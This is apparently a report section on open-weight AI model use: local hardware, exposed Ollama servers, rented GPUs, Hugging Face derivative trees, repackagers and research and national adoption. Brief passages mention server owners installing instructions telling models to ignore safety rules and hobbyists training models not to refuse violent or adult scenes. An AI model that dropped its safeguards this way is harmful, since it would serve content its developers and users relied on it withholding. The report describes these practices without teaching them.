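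Most people who run models locally seem to be technical, but the main AI questions in large surveys of programmers don't separate local models from hosted ones. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used AI coding agents at work at least weekly. That figure includes both remote agents and "local agents", which run on the developer's computer but can use a model hosted anywhere. Claude Code, for example, runs on a laptop but normally sends its text to Anthropic's servers. According to Tunguz, some Ollama users run Claude Code with open-weight models instead.

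Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs another large survey. Our World in Data notes that the survey's main AI question in 2026 was "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" This leaves out programmers who run models only as a hobby. The survey may also over-represent frequent visitors to the site, who are more likely to see it. The effect on the results for local models is unclear, because frequent visitors could be keener on tinkering than other programmers or less reliant on AI.

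### Hardware, uses and motives

The best descriptions of local users come from forums, where people volunteer details of their equipment and work. In the May 2026 posts that Verum Research studied, the most common complaint was too little memory. Many users have graphics cards with 12 or 16 GB, but the models they consider good enough have about 27 billion parameters and need about 17 GB even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Owners of smaller cards have to compress the model further, which makes its answers worse, or move part of it to the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it slow.

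People disagree about the best compromise between speed and capability. Tunguz (2026) counted the models mentioned in a discussion of more than 500 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, about replacing Claude or GPT with a local model for daily coding. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B received 33% of the mentions and Qwen 3.6 27B received 20%. The 35B model runs faster because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. One popular comment on r/LocalLLaMA called the 27B model "like 10 times smarter". The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The 27B model scored 77.2% and the 35B model scored 73.4%.

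Programming seems to be the most discussed use, though it is also where home machines perform worst. Verum Research reports that users who tried to reproduce their Claude or Cursor workflows found multi-step coding 10 to 15 times slower on consumer hardware.

In a small Hacker News thread from January 2026, one participant described using Qwen models for everyday work on a 24 GB graphics card in their company's server room. The models read invoices into spreadsheets, checked photographs of food packaging against expected ingredients, and sorted ingredients by whether they were vegan, halal or contained nuts. The company had spent about $1,000 on the equipment to see whether it was worthwhile. A recent task had taken three hours on this equipment, compared with two minutes through Claude's API. The participant's favourite was Whisper, a speech recognition model they now used to dictate almost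 everything they wrote.

One participant in that thread wanted privacy ("no need to send our data outside"), and another wanted something "off grid" with no charge for each use. Commenters in Tunguz's thread also valued free, offline use. Verum Research identifies one further group that avoids Meta's models because it distrusts the licence, and another that wants a model that does not refuse routine requests. It describes the second group as "not adversarial". That is probably true of most of them, but people with something to hide are unlikely to reveal it on a public forum.

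These sources all have a strong selection bias. Someone who spent a weekend getting a model to run is more likely to post about it than someone who pressed a button in LM Studio. Threads about replacing paid coding tools attract programmers, so they may make coding look more common than it is. Popular posts also reflect what members enjoy reading. Verum Research's sample of 265 posts is too small to measure the size of any group, and the January thread had only a handful of participants.

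Blue_Cosma, who started the *Ask HN* thread, was unsure how big the market for local AI was. Blue_Cosma had worked on private AI systems for three years, mainly for defence and industrial clients, and kept meeting more people researching local AI than people who had deployed it. Another participant doubted that many individuals ran models at all.

Forum growth suggests that interest in running models locally is rising quickly. The Reddit forum r/LocalLLM, a smaller relative of r/LocalLLaMA, gained 13,000 members in 2024, 86,000 in 2025 and 177,000 in 2026, according to The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM*. Some members may never run a model, but the doubling from 2025 to 2026 fits the growth that Ollama reports.

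### Ollama servers open to the internet

Researchers can observe some self-hosted models directly. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can change one setting to make it accept requests from other machines. They might do this to reach a home computer from a phone, or to share a model with colleagues. If nothing else blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then find the server and use it.

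The security firms SentinelOne and Censys searched for such servers for 293 days, apparently between March and December 2025. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, gives a total of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries, counting each machine on which Ollama responded to the scanners as a host. The scanners also queried each host for which models it had and what those models could do.

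China had a little over 30% of the hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum. The United States, Germany, France and South Korea came next, followed by India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Within countries, the hosts clustered around data centres and large cities. Virginia, a centre of the cloud industry, had 18% of American hosts, and Beijing had 30% of Chinese ones.

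The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order. The ranking stayed the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, sightings or days online. This gives some support to the view that power stays with a few model makers, though the people running these models could keep using their existing copies if all three companies stopped releasing new ones.

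| Feature | Share of hosts |
|---|---|
| At least one model in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M | 48% |
| Model set up to call tools, such as other software | 48% |
| Two or three models installed | 41% |
| Model with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% |
| "Thinking" model that reasons in several steps | 26% |
| Model that can interpret images | 22% |
| Twenty or more models installed | 1.5% |
| Standard "uncensored" instructions | at least 0.1% |

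Of the model files SentinelLABS saw, 72% used 4-bit formats and 19% used 16-bit formats. This heavy compression and the models' small sizes fit what people on the forums say about their hardware.

The last row of the table covers 201 hosts whose owners had installed ready-made instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS could see only instructions that the server revealed, so the true number is higher. Such instructions would be unnecessary for a model whose parameters someone had modified to stop it from refusing.

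About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all 7.23 million observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once. An observation means only that the scanners could reach the server, so these figures show how many servers stayed online but don't measure how much work they did, although SentinelLABS describes the persistent group as generating most of the "activity".

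Some of the hosts that appeared once may also be the same machines at new internet addresses, because home internet providers often change a customer's address. If the researchers identified hosts by address, they could have counted one home computer as several hosts.

It is also unclear how many of the hosts were in homes. SentinelLABS put 56% on fixed telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. In a broader grouping, only 32% were in its "Telecom/Residential" tier and another 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% did not fit any category. Hosts in the residential tier had more models installed but were less likely to be running one when scanned, as one would expect of personal computers that people turn on when they need them.

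The scan misses nearly everyone who uses Ollama with its default settings. Ollama had about 4.5 million monthly users in January 2026, so the 175,108 hosts the scan found would be about 4% of them even if each host belonged to a different user and all had been online at once. The scan also misses LM Studio, llama.cpp used on its own, and servers protected by a firewall or private network. The owners it does find are unusual because they have either a reason to share a model or a misconfigured machine.

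People who run a model to keep their data private can lose that privacy if their server is exposed to the internet. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory with three web requests. The memory could include users' conversations and passwords for other services. NewMaxx (2026) relays Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable then. Cyera's higher number may reflect growth since 2025, a different way of counting, or both. Ollama had fixed the flaw in February, but the original release notes did not mark the fix as a security update, so many owners did not know to install it.

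### Models on rented graphics cards

Many people who want to run their own model rent the hardware instead of buying it. Runpod rents out graphics cards to more than 500,000 developers and companies, and in March 2026 it published an analysis of what they run. Runpod classified the models automatically from its production logs and estimated customers' locations from their internet addresses (Daniels, 2026, *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*). A rental company can therefore learn which models its customers run without reading their prompts.

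Qwen had overtaken Llama as the language model that Runpod customers most often deployed themselves, and almost nobody used Llama 4. But Llama was the most common model on the exposed Ollama servers. The scan of those servers began earlier, which may explain some of the difference. People may also leave an old model on a home machine for months because it costs them nothing, while Runpod customers pay by the hour and have more reason to look for a better model.

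Much of the work on Runpod involves images and video rather than chatbots. About 70% of image workflows there use ComfyUI, a program in which users connect the steps of the process in a diagram. Video jobs that sharpen or enlarge existing footage outnumber those that create new footage by two to one, because customers make many cheap drafts and improve only the best. Surveys and routers that track text do not capture any of this work.

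Nearly two-thirds of Runpod's users work in industries other than AI, and health and finance are the largest of these among businesses. Runpod (2026) reports customers in 183 countries. The United States has the most, India comes second, and Europe accounts for nearly a third of traffic. Runpod's technology chief describes the data as a record of what customers use to make money, but the service also has hobbyists, and not all of them use it for that. The data also come from only one company, and large businesses that rent from Amazon or Microsoft may behave differently.

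### How far home machines lag behind

A model that fits on one high-end gaming card is roughly as good as the best models in the world were 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models that can run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, with the leading models on four measures. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about eight months earlier. On a test of difficult science questions, though, the Qwen model scored 71% to o1's 75%.

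Epoch cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. Users' experience supports this. Qwen 3.6 27B came within three points of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, but one programmer in Tunguz's thread compared the similar 35B model to a junior colleague who needs a lot of guidance, and Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, to a senior one who can help design the software. The programmer estimated that the local model made work 5 times faster and Opus 15 times faster.

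The estimate for gaming cards dates from August 2025. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, includes a newer estimate from May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are far too large for a gaming card, so home users must be further behind. If the August 2025 estimate still holds, a good gaming card in December 2026 can run models about as capable as the best ones from between December 2025 and June 2026.

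People with more money can get closer. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, tracked the best model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most Apple offered. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. (These scores are not comparable with Epoch's older ones, presumably because Artificial Analysis since made the index harder.) The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The improvement may also be smaller in practice. The latest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop only if many of its parameters are stored at about 2 bits each, which probably makes it worse than the full version.

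Few people own such machines. Steam's hardware survey, the usual source on home graphics cards, covers people who play computer games, and they are more likely than other people to own a powerful card. It also counts cards whose owners have never run a language model and misses workstations bought only for AI. Millions of people evidently run local models on less powerful hardware, but most of them are probably using models well below the best that a home computer can run. One commenter on Hacker News in 2026 wouldn't bother with local models without either an RTX 5090 or a pair of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers.

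## Who modifies models

Hundreds of thousands of people have probably modified an open-weight model in a simple way, by compressing it or training a small adapter, often only once or twice. A much smaller number of repackagers, hobbyists and companies make the modified models that many other people use. Specialists make the most extensive modifications.

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers 1,122,334 models that 247,838 accounts had published on the Hugging Face Hub by December 2024, an average of about 4.5 each. The Hub probably had around 7 million users at the time, since Hugging Face reports that the number nearly doubled to 13 million in 2025, so about one user in thirty had published a model. This is only a rough guide to the number of modifiers, because some accounts belong to companies, some people train small models from scratch,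 and many others modify a model without publishing the result.

### How the Hub records a derivative

When people upload a modified model to the Hub, they can name the model they started from. The Hub stores this as a tag that begins with "base_model" and gives the parent model's account and name. Researchers follow these tags from model to model to build family trees.

For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the Hub on 3 February 2026. They looked for each model's parent in its base-model tag or, if that was missing, in other places such as the settings file that comes with an adapter. They found a usable link to a parent for 750,495 models, or 29%. This fits *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), which found that fewer than 30%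 of models named a parent.

The remaining 71% include original models and derivatives whose makers left the field blank. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, describes the record as "almost entirely on the honor system". Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

Software can sometimes identify a model's undocumented parent, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly. The tool in *modelDNA* samples 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1% or 2% of the file at 16 bits, and compares the sample with those from other models. It can also estimate how much of each parent went into a merge. Mistakes can be serious because a match may amount to an accusation of copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's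 Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model.

### Why the totals for Qwen differ

Alibaba's Qwen models have more derivatives than any other family, but published totals range from 113,000 to 300,000.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 113,000 | February and March 2026 | Models that use a Qwen model as their base |
| Over 200,000 | February and March 2026 | All models with a Qwen tag |
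| 151,448 | August 2026 | Qwen-based models on the Hub |
| Over 300,000 | August 2026 | Derivatives by Alibaba's own count |

Both early totals appear in Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), published on 3 February, and again in the company's spring review. The third total comes from Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes.

New Qwen derivatives can explain the rise from 113,000 to 151,448. The difference is 38,448 models over the 192 days between the February article and Hugging Face's August report, or about 200 a day. The report gives a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day for the first seven months of the year.

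The count of 200,000 is higher because it includes models that carry a Qwen tag without naming a Qwen model as their base. Some of these are probably more distant descendants. For example, someone who fine-tunes a repackager's copy of Qwen may name that copy as the base.

Alibaba gave its figure of more than 300,000 in an emailed statement, according to Fortune (2026). If the looser Hugging Face count grew at the same rate as the stricter one, it would have reached about 268,000 by August. Alibaba may therefore have used a similarly loose definition and added models from other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

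Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule. They count a derivative only if its tag names one of the text generators they track and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that repackagers only converted for home use. By this rule, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Lambert and Brand's 69% is Qwen's share of new derivatives of text generators, not of all modified models. Qwen's 113,000 derivatives were only about 17% of the roughly 650,000 that Wei and colleagues found on the Hub that February. *Spanner* (2026), another paper on models' ancestry, reports that only 441,895 of the Hub's 3,265,679 models had the text-generation tag on 23 November 2026.

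February may also have been an unusually good month for Qwen, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 then. But Qwen's share was at least 40% every month from May 2025 to March 2026. The five-download threshold does not exclude all junk either. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam.

Still, Qwen is clearly the first choice of people who modify text generators, and model size is probably a large part of the reason. DeepSeek's account had more downloads than Qwen's once researchers removed repeats, yet Hugging Face counted only 6,000 DeepSeek derivatives. DeepSeek's best-known models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while Alibaba publishes many models small enough to fine-tune on one graphics card.

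### Adapters, fine-tunes, compressed copies and merges

Wei and colleagues also sorted the derivatives by how people made them.

| Kind of derivative | Number on 3 February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41% |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | 37% |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | 19% |
| Merge | 14,455 | 2% |

Nearly four in five derivatives therefore involved some training, but much of it was light because adapters are small. Some of the 243,502 fine-tunes probably also began as adapters, which their makers then permanently added to the original parameters.

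The merge category is unreliable in a different way. Wei and colleagues give NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as one example, linking it to a Google image model and a Qwen language model. Those two models have different structures, so nobody could have averaged their parameters position by position. NVIDIA more likely joined them as parts of a larger system, so true merges may be even rarer than the table suggests.

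People modify image models and language models differently. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 of the Hub's better-documented models and found that people rarely quantized vision models (fewer than 0.15% of the models in the map), while quantized copies made up a large share of the language models. Merging was about 35 times more common for language models. Adapters had become the usual way to modify image generators. They made up about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, and a far higher proportion of those of the newer Flux. People who modified image classifiers nearly always used full fine-tuning.

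Compressed (quantized) copies make up a larger share when measured by downloads than they do in the table. Longpre and colleagues had experts label a sample of the most popular models by hand. In that sample, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Models made with adapters or similar light methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, and merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

Many derivatives seem to have taken little effort to publish. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had a card labeled as automatically generated, which suggests that their makers kept the text the training software produced. Some of these uploads are probably exercises by people learning to fine-tune.

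Laufer and colleagues also found that modification tends to make a model narrower. Original models with many descendants often support a long list of languages, while the descendants usually list one or a few, most often English. This is reasonable for someone who needs a model for one job, but it means that a large number of derivatives is weak evidence that open weights are reaching speakers of neglected languages.

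### Few people build on a derivative

One family tree in the study by Laufer and colleagues starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, thirteen as quantized copies and five as fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so the other 128 models all came from the work of two modifiers. A few trees on the Hub are nearly 40 generations deep.

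Most derivatives have no descendants at all. Wei and colleagues found only 29,286 models that had both a parent and at least one child, fewer than one in twenty of the derivatives in their data. They then examined whether later modifiers preferred each of these models or its parent. For every model, they looked at the derivatives that people published in the 90 days after its release, and calculated:

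index = (*X* − *Z*) ÷ (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

Here *X* is the number of new models built only on the modified model, *Z* is the number built only on its parent, and *Y* is the number built on both. If three new models use only the modified model, two use only the parent and one merges the two, the index is (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The index would be 1 if every new model used only the modified model and −1 if every new model used only the parent.

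The average was −0.53, and the most common result was close to −1. The comparison favors parent models, because many come from a large developer and are already well known. A model without descendants may also have many users, especially if it is a compressed copy that people download to run. But the result supports critics who think a few developers keep most of the influence, because although many thousands of people modify models, most later modifiers start from the original developer's version.

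Modifiers also seldom improve a model together. Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of models had any comments or pull requests (proposed changes to the files). Where there was activity, it lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Most outside proposals concerned the documentation. Mark Zuckerberg's comparison between open models and Linux is weakest on collaboration, because nobody can read a model's parameters and fix a few by hand the way a programmer can correct one line of Linux and send the correction to its maintainers. People who want a better model usually train a separate version and leave the original unchanged.

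The six-week figure in Hugging Face's spring review also comes from these 43 days, and the review describes it as the average length of "engagement". The figure measures public discussion. It is not direct evidence of how long people use a model, since someone whose model works well has little reason to post about it.

Communities often outlast the models they discuss. Choksi and colleagues followed people who use MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips, and found that they gathered around each new model, often to solve problems with running it, and then moved to the next. Groups interested in art, finance and roleplay did the same.

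### Repackagers choose what many people can run

Many home users never download a developer's own files. They use a copy that a repackager has converted to the format their software needs, often at a size that fits their computer.

Three such accounts received over 22% of downloads of models published in the year to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The largest was lmstudio-community, which supplies models for the LM Studio app and had 16.4%. The account comfy, with 5.4%, prepares image and video models for ComfyUI, and mlx-community, with 2.6%, converts models for Apple computers. Together, the three accounts had a larger share than the official DeepSeek and Qwen accounts, which had 14.2% between them.

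Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud companies, because they turn a developer's latest work into something that ordinary users can run. Hugging Face's spring review concludes that they "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". In practice, they make several choices for the user:

- They decide which models to convert and how soon. A model that nobody has converted is out of reach for people who depend on an app.
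- They choose the number of bits per parameter. If they choose too few, a user may blame the developer for mistakes that come from the compression.
- They package the settings that come with the model, including the template that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. An error there can make a good model give poor answers.

Repackagers can also defeat a developer's attempt to control who gets a model. Meta required people to share their contact details and accept its licence before downloading Llama 3 8B. Choksi and colleagues examined one discussion in which a complaint about a rejected request drew 53 replies. In another thread, users suggested copies that others had re-uploaded without the restriction.

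Repackagers have limited power because anyone with enough disk space can convert a model with free software. If lmstudio-community stopped publishing or began publishing bad copies, other accounts could quickly replace it. One of them, bartowski, already publishes compressed versions of many popular models. Repackagers' power comes mostly from convenience, since users tend to take the first copy an app shows them.

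Unsloth influences modifiers as well as users. It publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, and Hugging Face's August report ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Its total should be between Google's 82,506 and Meta's total, which the report's ratios imply is about 58,000.

Many people who fine-tune Qwen may be starting from Unsloth's copy of it. Any flaw in that copy could pass into thousands of other models. Lambert and Brand's method would miss a fine-tune whose tag named only Unsloth's copy, because the copy is not on their list of established developers' models.

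### Hobbyists who train image and roleplay models

In the 2025 study by Laufer and colleagues, the model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Hobbyists commonly train adapters for it to add something the original cannot draw reliably, such as a particular person, cartoon character or style of illustration. They collect a few dozen pictures, caption each one, and train the adapter to reproduce what the pictures have in common. Other people can then load the finished file alongside the original model.

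Stable Diffusion attracted hobbyists after its release in August 2022, and some of them used an even lighter method called textual inversion. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a short list of numbers that acts as a new word, which users can put in their prompts to generate a particular style or object. Longpre and colleagues found that sd-concepts-library, a shared collection of such additions, received 2.8% of all downloads in their five years of data, more than the 2.3% for DeepSeek's official account.

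A single hobbyist can attract a large following. The account WarriorMama777 publishes OrangeMix, a set of anime image generators made largely by merging versions of Stable Diffusion. Choksi and colleagues ranked models by how many people took part in their discussions each week, and OrangeMix was among the top ten or so, alongside models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral. Its users exchanged advice on prompts and asked whether they could sell the pictures.

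OrangeMix also shows how unclear a derivative's origins can be. Its maker warns that many of the models merged into it contain parameters from a leaked commercial model, and that the company behind that model trained it on image sites whose use some people might consider illegal. Any model that OrangeMix is merged into has the same problem.

Roleplay is a popular use for modified language models. Hobbyists fine-tune them on stories and conversations so that they write more vividly and stay in character, and some also train them not to refuse adult or violent scenes. Merging suits this group because it needs little computing power and no new data. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had about 30% more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. They caution that merging may not be the cause, since people may choose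 the best models to merge.

Many modifiers pay little attention to the original developer's terms. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs, each made up of a parent model and a model derived from it, and found that about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 48,000, had different licences. The changes usually made the terms looser. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. Modifiers who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such conditions. Some may have picked a familiar licence without reading the original, but listing a different licence does not necessarily free them from the original terms.

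Hobbyists can still compete with large companies for attention. According to Hugging Face, individual users were the fourth most popular source of new trending models on its Hub in 2025. This is good evidence that open weights spread the ability to develop AI as well as to use it, though most of these individuals depend on companies for new original models.

### Companies that retrain models for their own products

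Most commercially modified models do not appear on the Hub. Anysphere, which built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot AI model, and Airbnb, which customised Qwen models, can profit from their versions without publishing them, and publishing would help competitors.

Private derivatives may be used far more than public ones, judging by the traffic to customised models at the hosting company Fireworks. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories privately hold many more models than public sites host, although outsiders cannot count them.

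A company that sells a retrained model needs resources that most hobbyists lack. These include data that the original developer did not use, such as records of which code suggestions programmers accept or reject. The company also needs engineers who can tell whether training has improved or damaged the model, and enough customers to fund retraining when a better original model appears. Anysphere did not have to pay for the first, most general stage of training, because Moonshot had already done it.

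Some businesses develop their own models. Hugging Face names the Chinese internet companies Xiaohongshu, Bilibili, Xiaomi and Meituan, which had concentrated on apps before they began to train and release models. It attributes the change partly to open-weight models making strong reasoning cheap enough for companies to build on in-house.

Companies without the hardware to fine-tune a model can pay someone else to run the training. Thinking Machines, an American startup, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers supply the data and control the training method, while Thinking Machines runs the work on its own servers. The service trains LoRA adapters, so many customers can share one copy of a large original model. Customers can therefore fine-tune models too large for any computer they own.

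Every model that Tinker offered as of March 2026 had open weights, according to Hugging Face's spring review. An outside company cannot train an adapter without the original parameters, so only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it chooses, could sell a similar service for that model. Open weights let other firms compete for this business. Customers who use such a service give up some independence, since the provider handles their training data and can refuse to serve them.

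There seems to be no reliable survey of how many companies fine-tune models. Mozilla's figure for developers who find fine-tuning difficult doesn't measure this, because others presumably fine-tuned without trouble and some who reported difficulty may have given up before training anything. Cost may help explain why a16z found large companies moving from fine-tuning to better prompts. Writing prompts is cheaper than fine-tuning, and prompts usually need only small changes when a company switches to a newer model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a startup whose whole product depends on doing one task better or more cheaply than a general model can.

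Outsiders can rarely check which original model a commercial product contains. Tools like the one in *modelDNA* have to read the model's parameters, which a company that sells access through an app keeps on its servers.

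## Researchers, public bodies and users in poorer countries

Since 2023, more than half of published papers on language technology have used at least one open-weight language model, but researchers in richer countries use these models more than researchers in poorer countries do. Most people in poorer countries who use an open-weight model probably do so through a free chatbot such as DeepSeek's, and a free closed chatbot could help them in much the same way.

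### Papers that use open-weight models

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. The team used a Gemma model to list the models used in each paper, and a manual check of 100 papers found it 94.6% accurate. From 2023 on, 53.6% of the papers used an open-weight language model, 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and many used both.

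Most of the open-weight models were small, with a median of 8 billion parameters. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788.

People who study language models are not typical scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model for research. Papers that used only one model family are better evidence of what researchers choose, because most papers that used several compared them, which gave researchers a reason to include open-weight models whatever they preferred. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family, half of them Qwen, and 44.2% used OpenAI's GPT models, down from 80.9% in 2023.

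Counts of how often papers mention a model are much weaker evidence. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers and found Llama ahead of Qwen in every complete quarter up to mid-2026. But in the full texts that Dunivin studied, Qwen led by 2026, with 22.0% of single-family papers compared with 8.6% for Llama. The two collections differ, and an abstract can also name a model only as background and omit the one the researchers used.

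Dunivin found 339,787 papers that seemed to name a model, but only 167,451 passed all the checks. The others included papers with false matches (SOLAR is a language model, but "solar" usually refers to the sun), papers that only discussed a model, and papers that only disclosed using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, also found that open-weight models dominate. Papers that used larger models appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations. Using small models may limit some scientists' work, but well-funded laboratories can afford larger models and have other advantages that could explain the difference.

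### Research that needs the parameters

Some research is impossible without a model's parameters. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. They record the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes a sentence, change some, and see whether the answer changes. An ordinary API returns only the output, so outsiders cannot do this with a closed model.

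Other experiments are possible with a closed model, but their results are harder to interpret. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions depend on assumptions that researchers can justify only with information available for open-weight models. For example, if a company adds hidden instructions to every prompt, a researcher could mistake their effect for a property of the model.

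Researchers can't answer every question about a model from its parameters alone. To find out whether a model was trained on the test questions, for example, they usually need information about the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold.

Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment years later. In the study by Dong and colleagues, 34.3% of papers that used closed models had used at least one that was shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every model they used from the three big closed developers had been shut down. A downloaded model doesn't expire, and even renting an open-weight model from a host provides some of this benefit, because someone else can download the same parameters later. But the paper has to identify the exact model, and 19% of references to open-weight models did not even give the number of parameters.

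Privacy is another reason to hold a copy. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that open models give researchers more control over private data, such as confidential interviews. It warns that not everyone has the hardware, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 8 GB of memory just to load. Quantization can halve that, but a laptop may still be slow for a project with thousands of interviews.

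### Researchers in richer countries use them more

Dong and colleagues found that richer countries tend to use open-weight language models in a larger share of their papers. A country whose share was 10 percentage points higher typically had a GDP per person 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. One would expect the opposite if open weights mainly helped researchers who could not afford closed models. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth, which fits the fact that a paid API requires no powerful computer. These are correlations, and richer countries differ in many other ways.

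The comparison also puts BERT, a language model from 2018, and similar older models in a separate category. Their parameters are public too, and most can run on an ordinary computer. In 2025, countries where these models' share was 10 percentage points higher were 26% poorer. Researchers in poorer countries therefore do seem to benefit from downloadable models, but those models are years out of date.

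Use of the largest open-weight models is spread least evenly across institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution has an equal share of use and close to 1 if a single institution has nearly all of it. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, and 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and for open-weight models of up to 10 billion. All these figures have fallen since the models first appeared, so access is spreading, but more slowly for models that need expensive hardware.

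China accounts for much of the recent growth. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. For other countries' open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Chinese researchers thus favour Chinese models rather than open weights in general. Dunivin could not separate the effects of price, language, performance and access. The country of the first or last author was known for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

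### Governments and public services

The evidence that public bodies benefit is much weaker, because the best-known examples are programmes to develop models rather than services that use them. Hugging Face argues that open weights let a government fine-tune a model on local data under its own laws and run it on domestic hardware. In mid-2025 South Korea chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to develop competitive national models. Three South Korean models were trending on the Hub at the same time in February 2026. In March 2026, South Korea and the American startup Reflection AI announced a data-centre partnership. Switzerland and the European Union have also funded open models.

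These programmes don't provide an example of public use that identifies the agency, the model, the computers it runs on and the job it does. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that South Korean public services use generative AI, but it does not name the models, and it describes the country as one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing markets. Some agencies may run open-weight models without publicising it.

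Governments have a reason to want a model's parameters. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek because of alleged security risks, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). An agency that ran its own copy would not have to send data to DeepSeek's servers, but it would need computers and skilled staff, which poorer governments are more likely to lack.

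### DeepSeek's share of use by country

DeepSeek's chatbot is most popular where American services are restricted or hard to get. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Use was low in North America and Europe.

DeepSeek can have a large share and still have few users. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people used any AI service in the first half of 2025. If DeepSeek's share is a share of these users, multiplying it by those estimates gives a rough idea of its reach.

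| Country | People aged 15 to 64 who use AI | DeepSeek's share | Implied DeepSeek users aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 89% | about 14% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 56% | about 4% |
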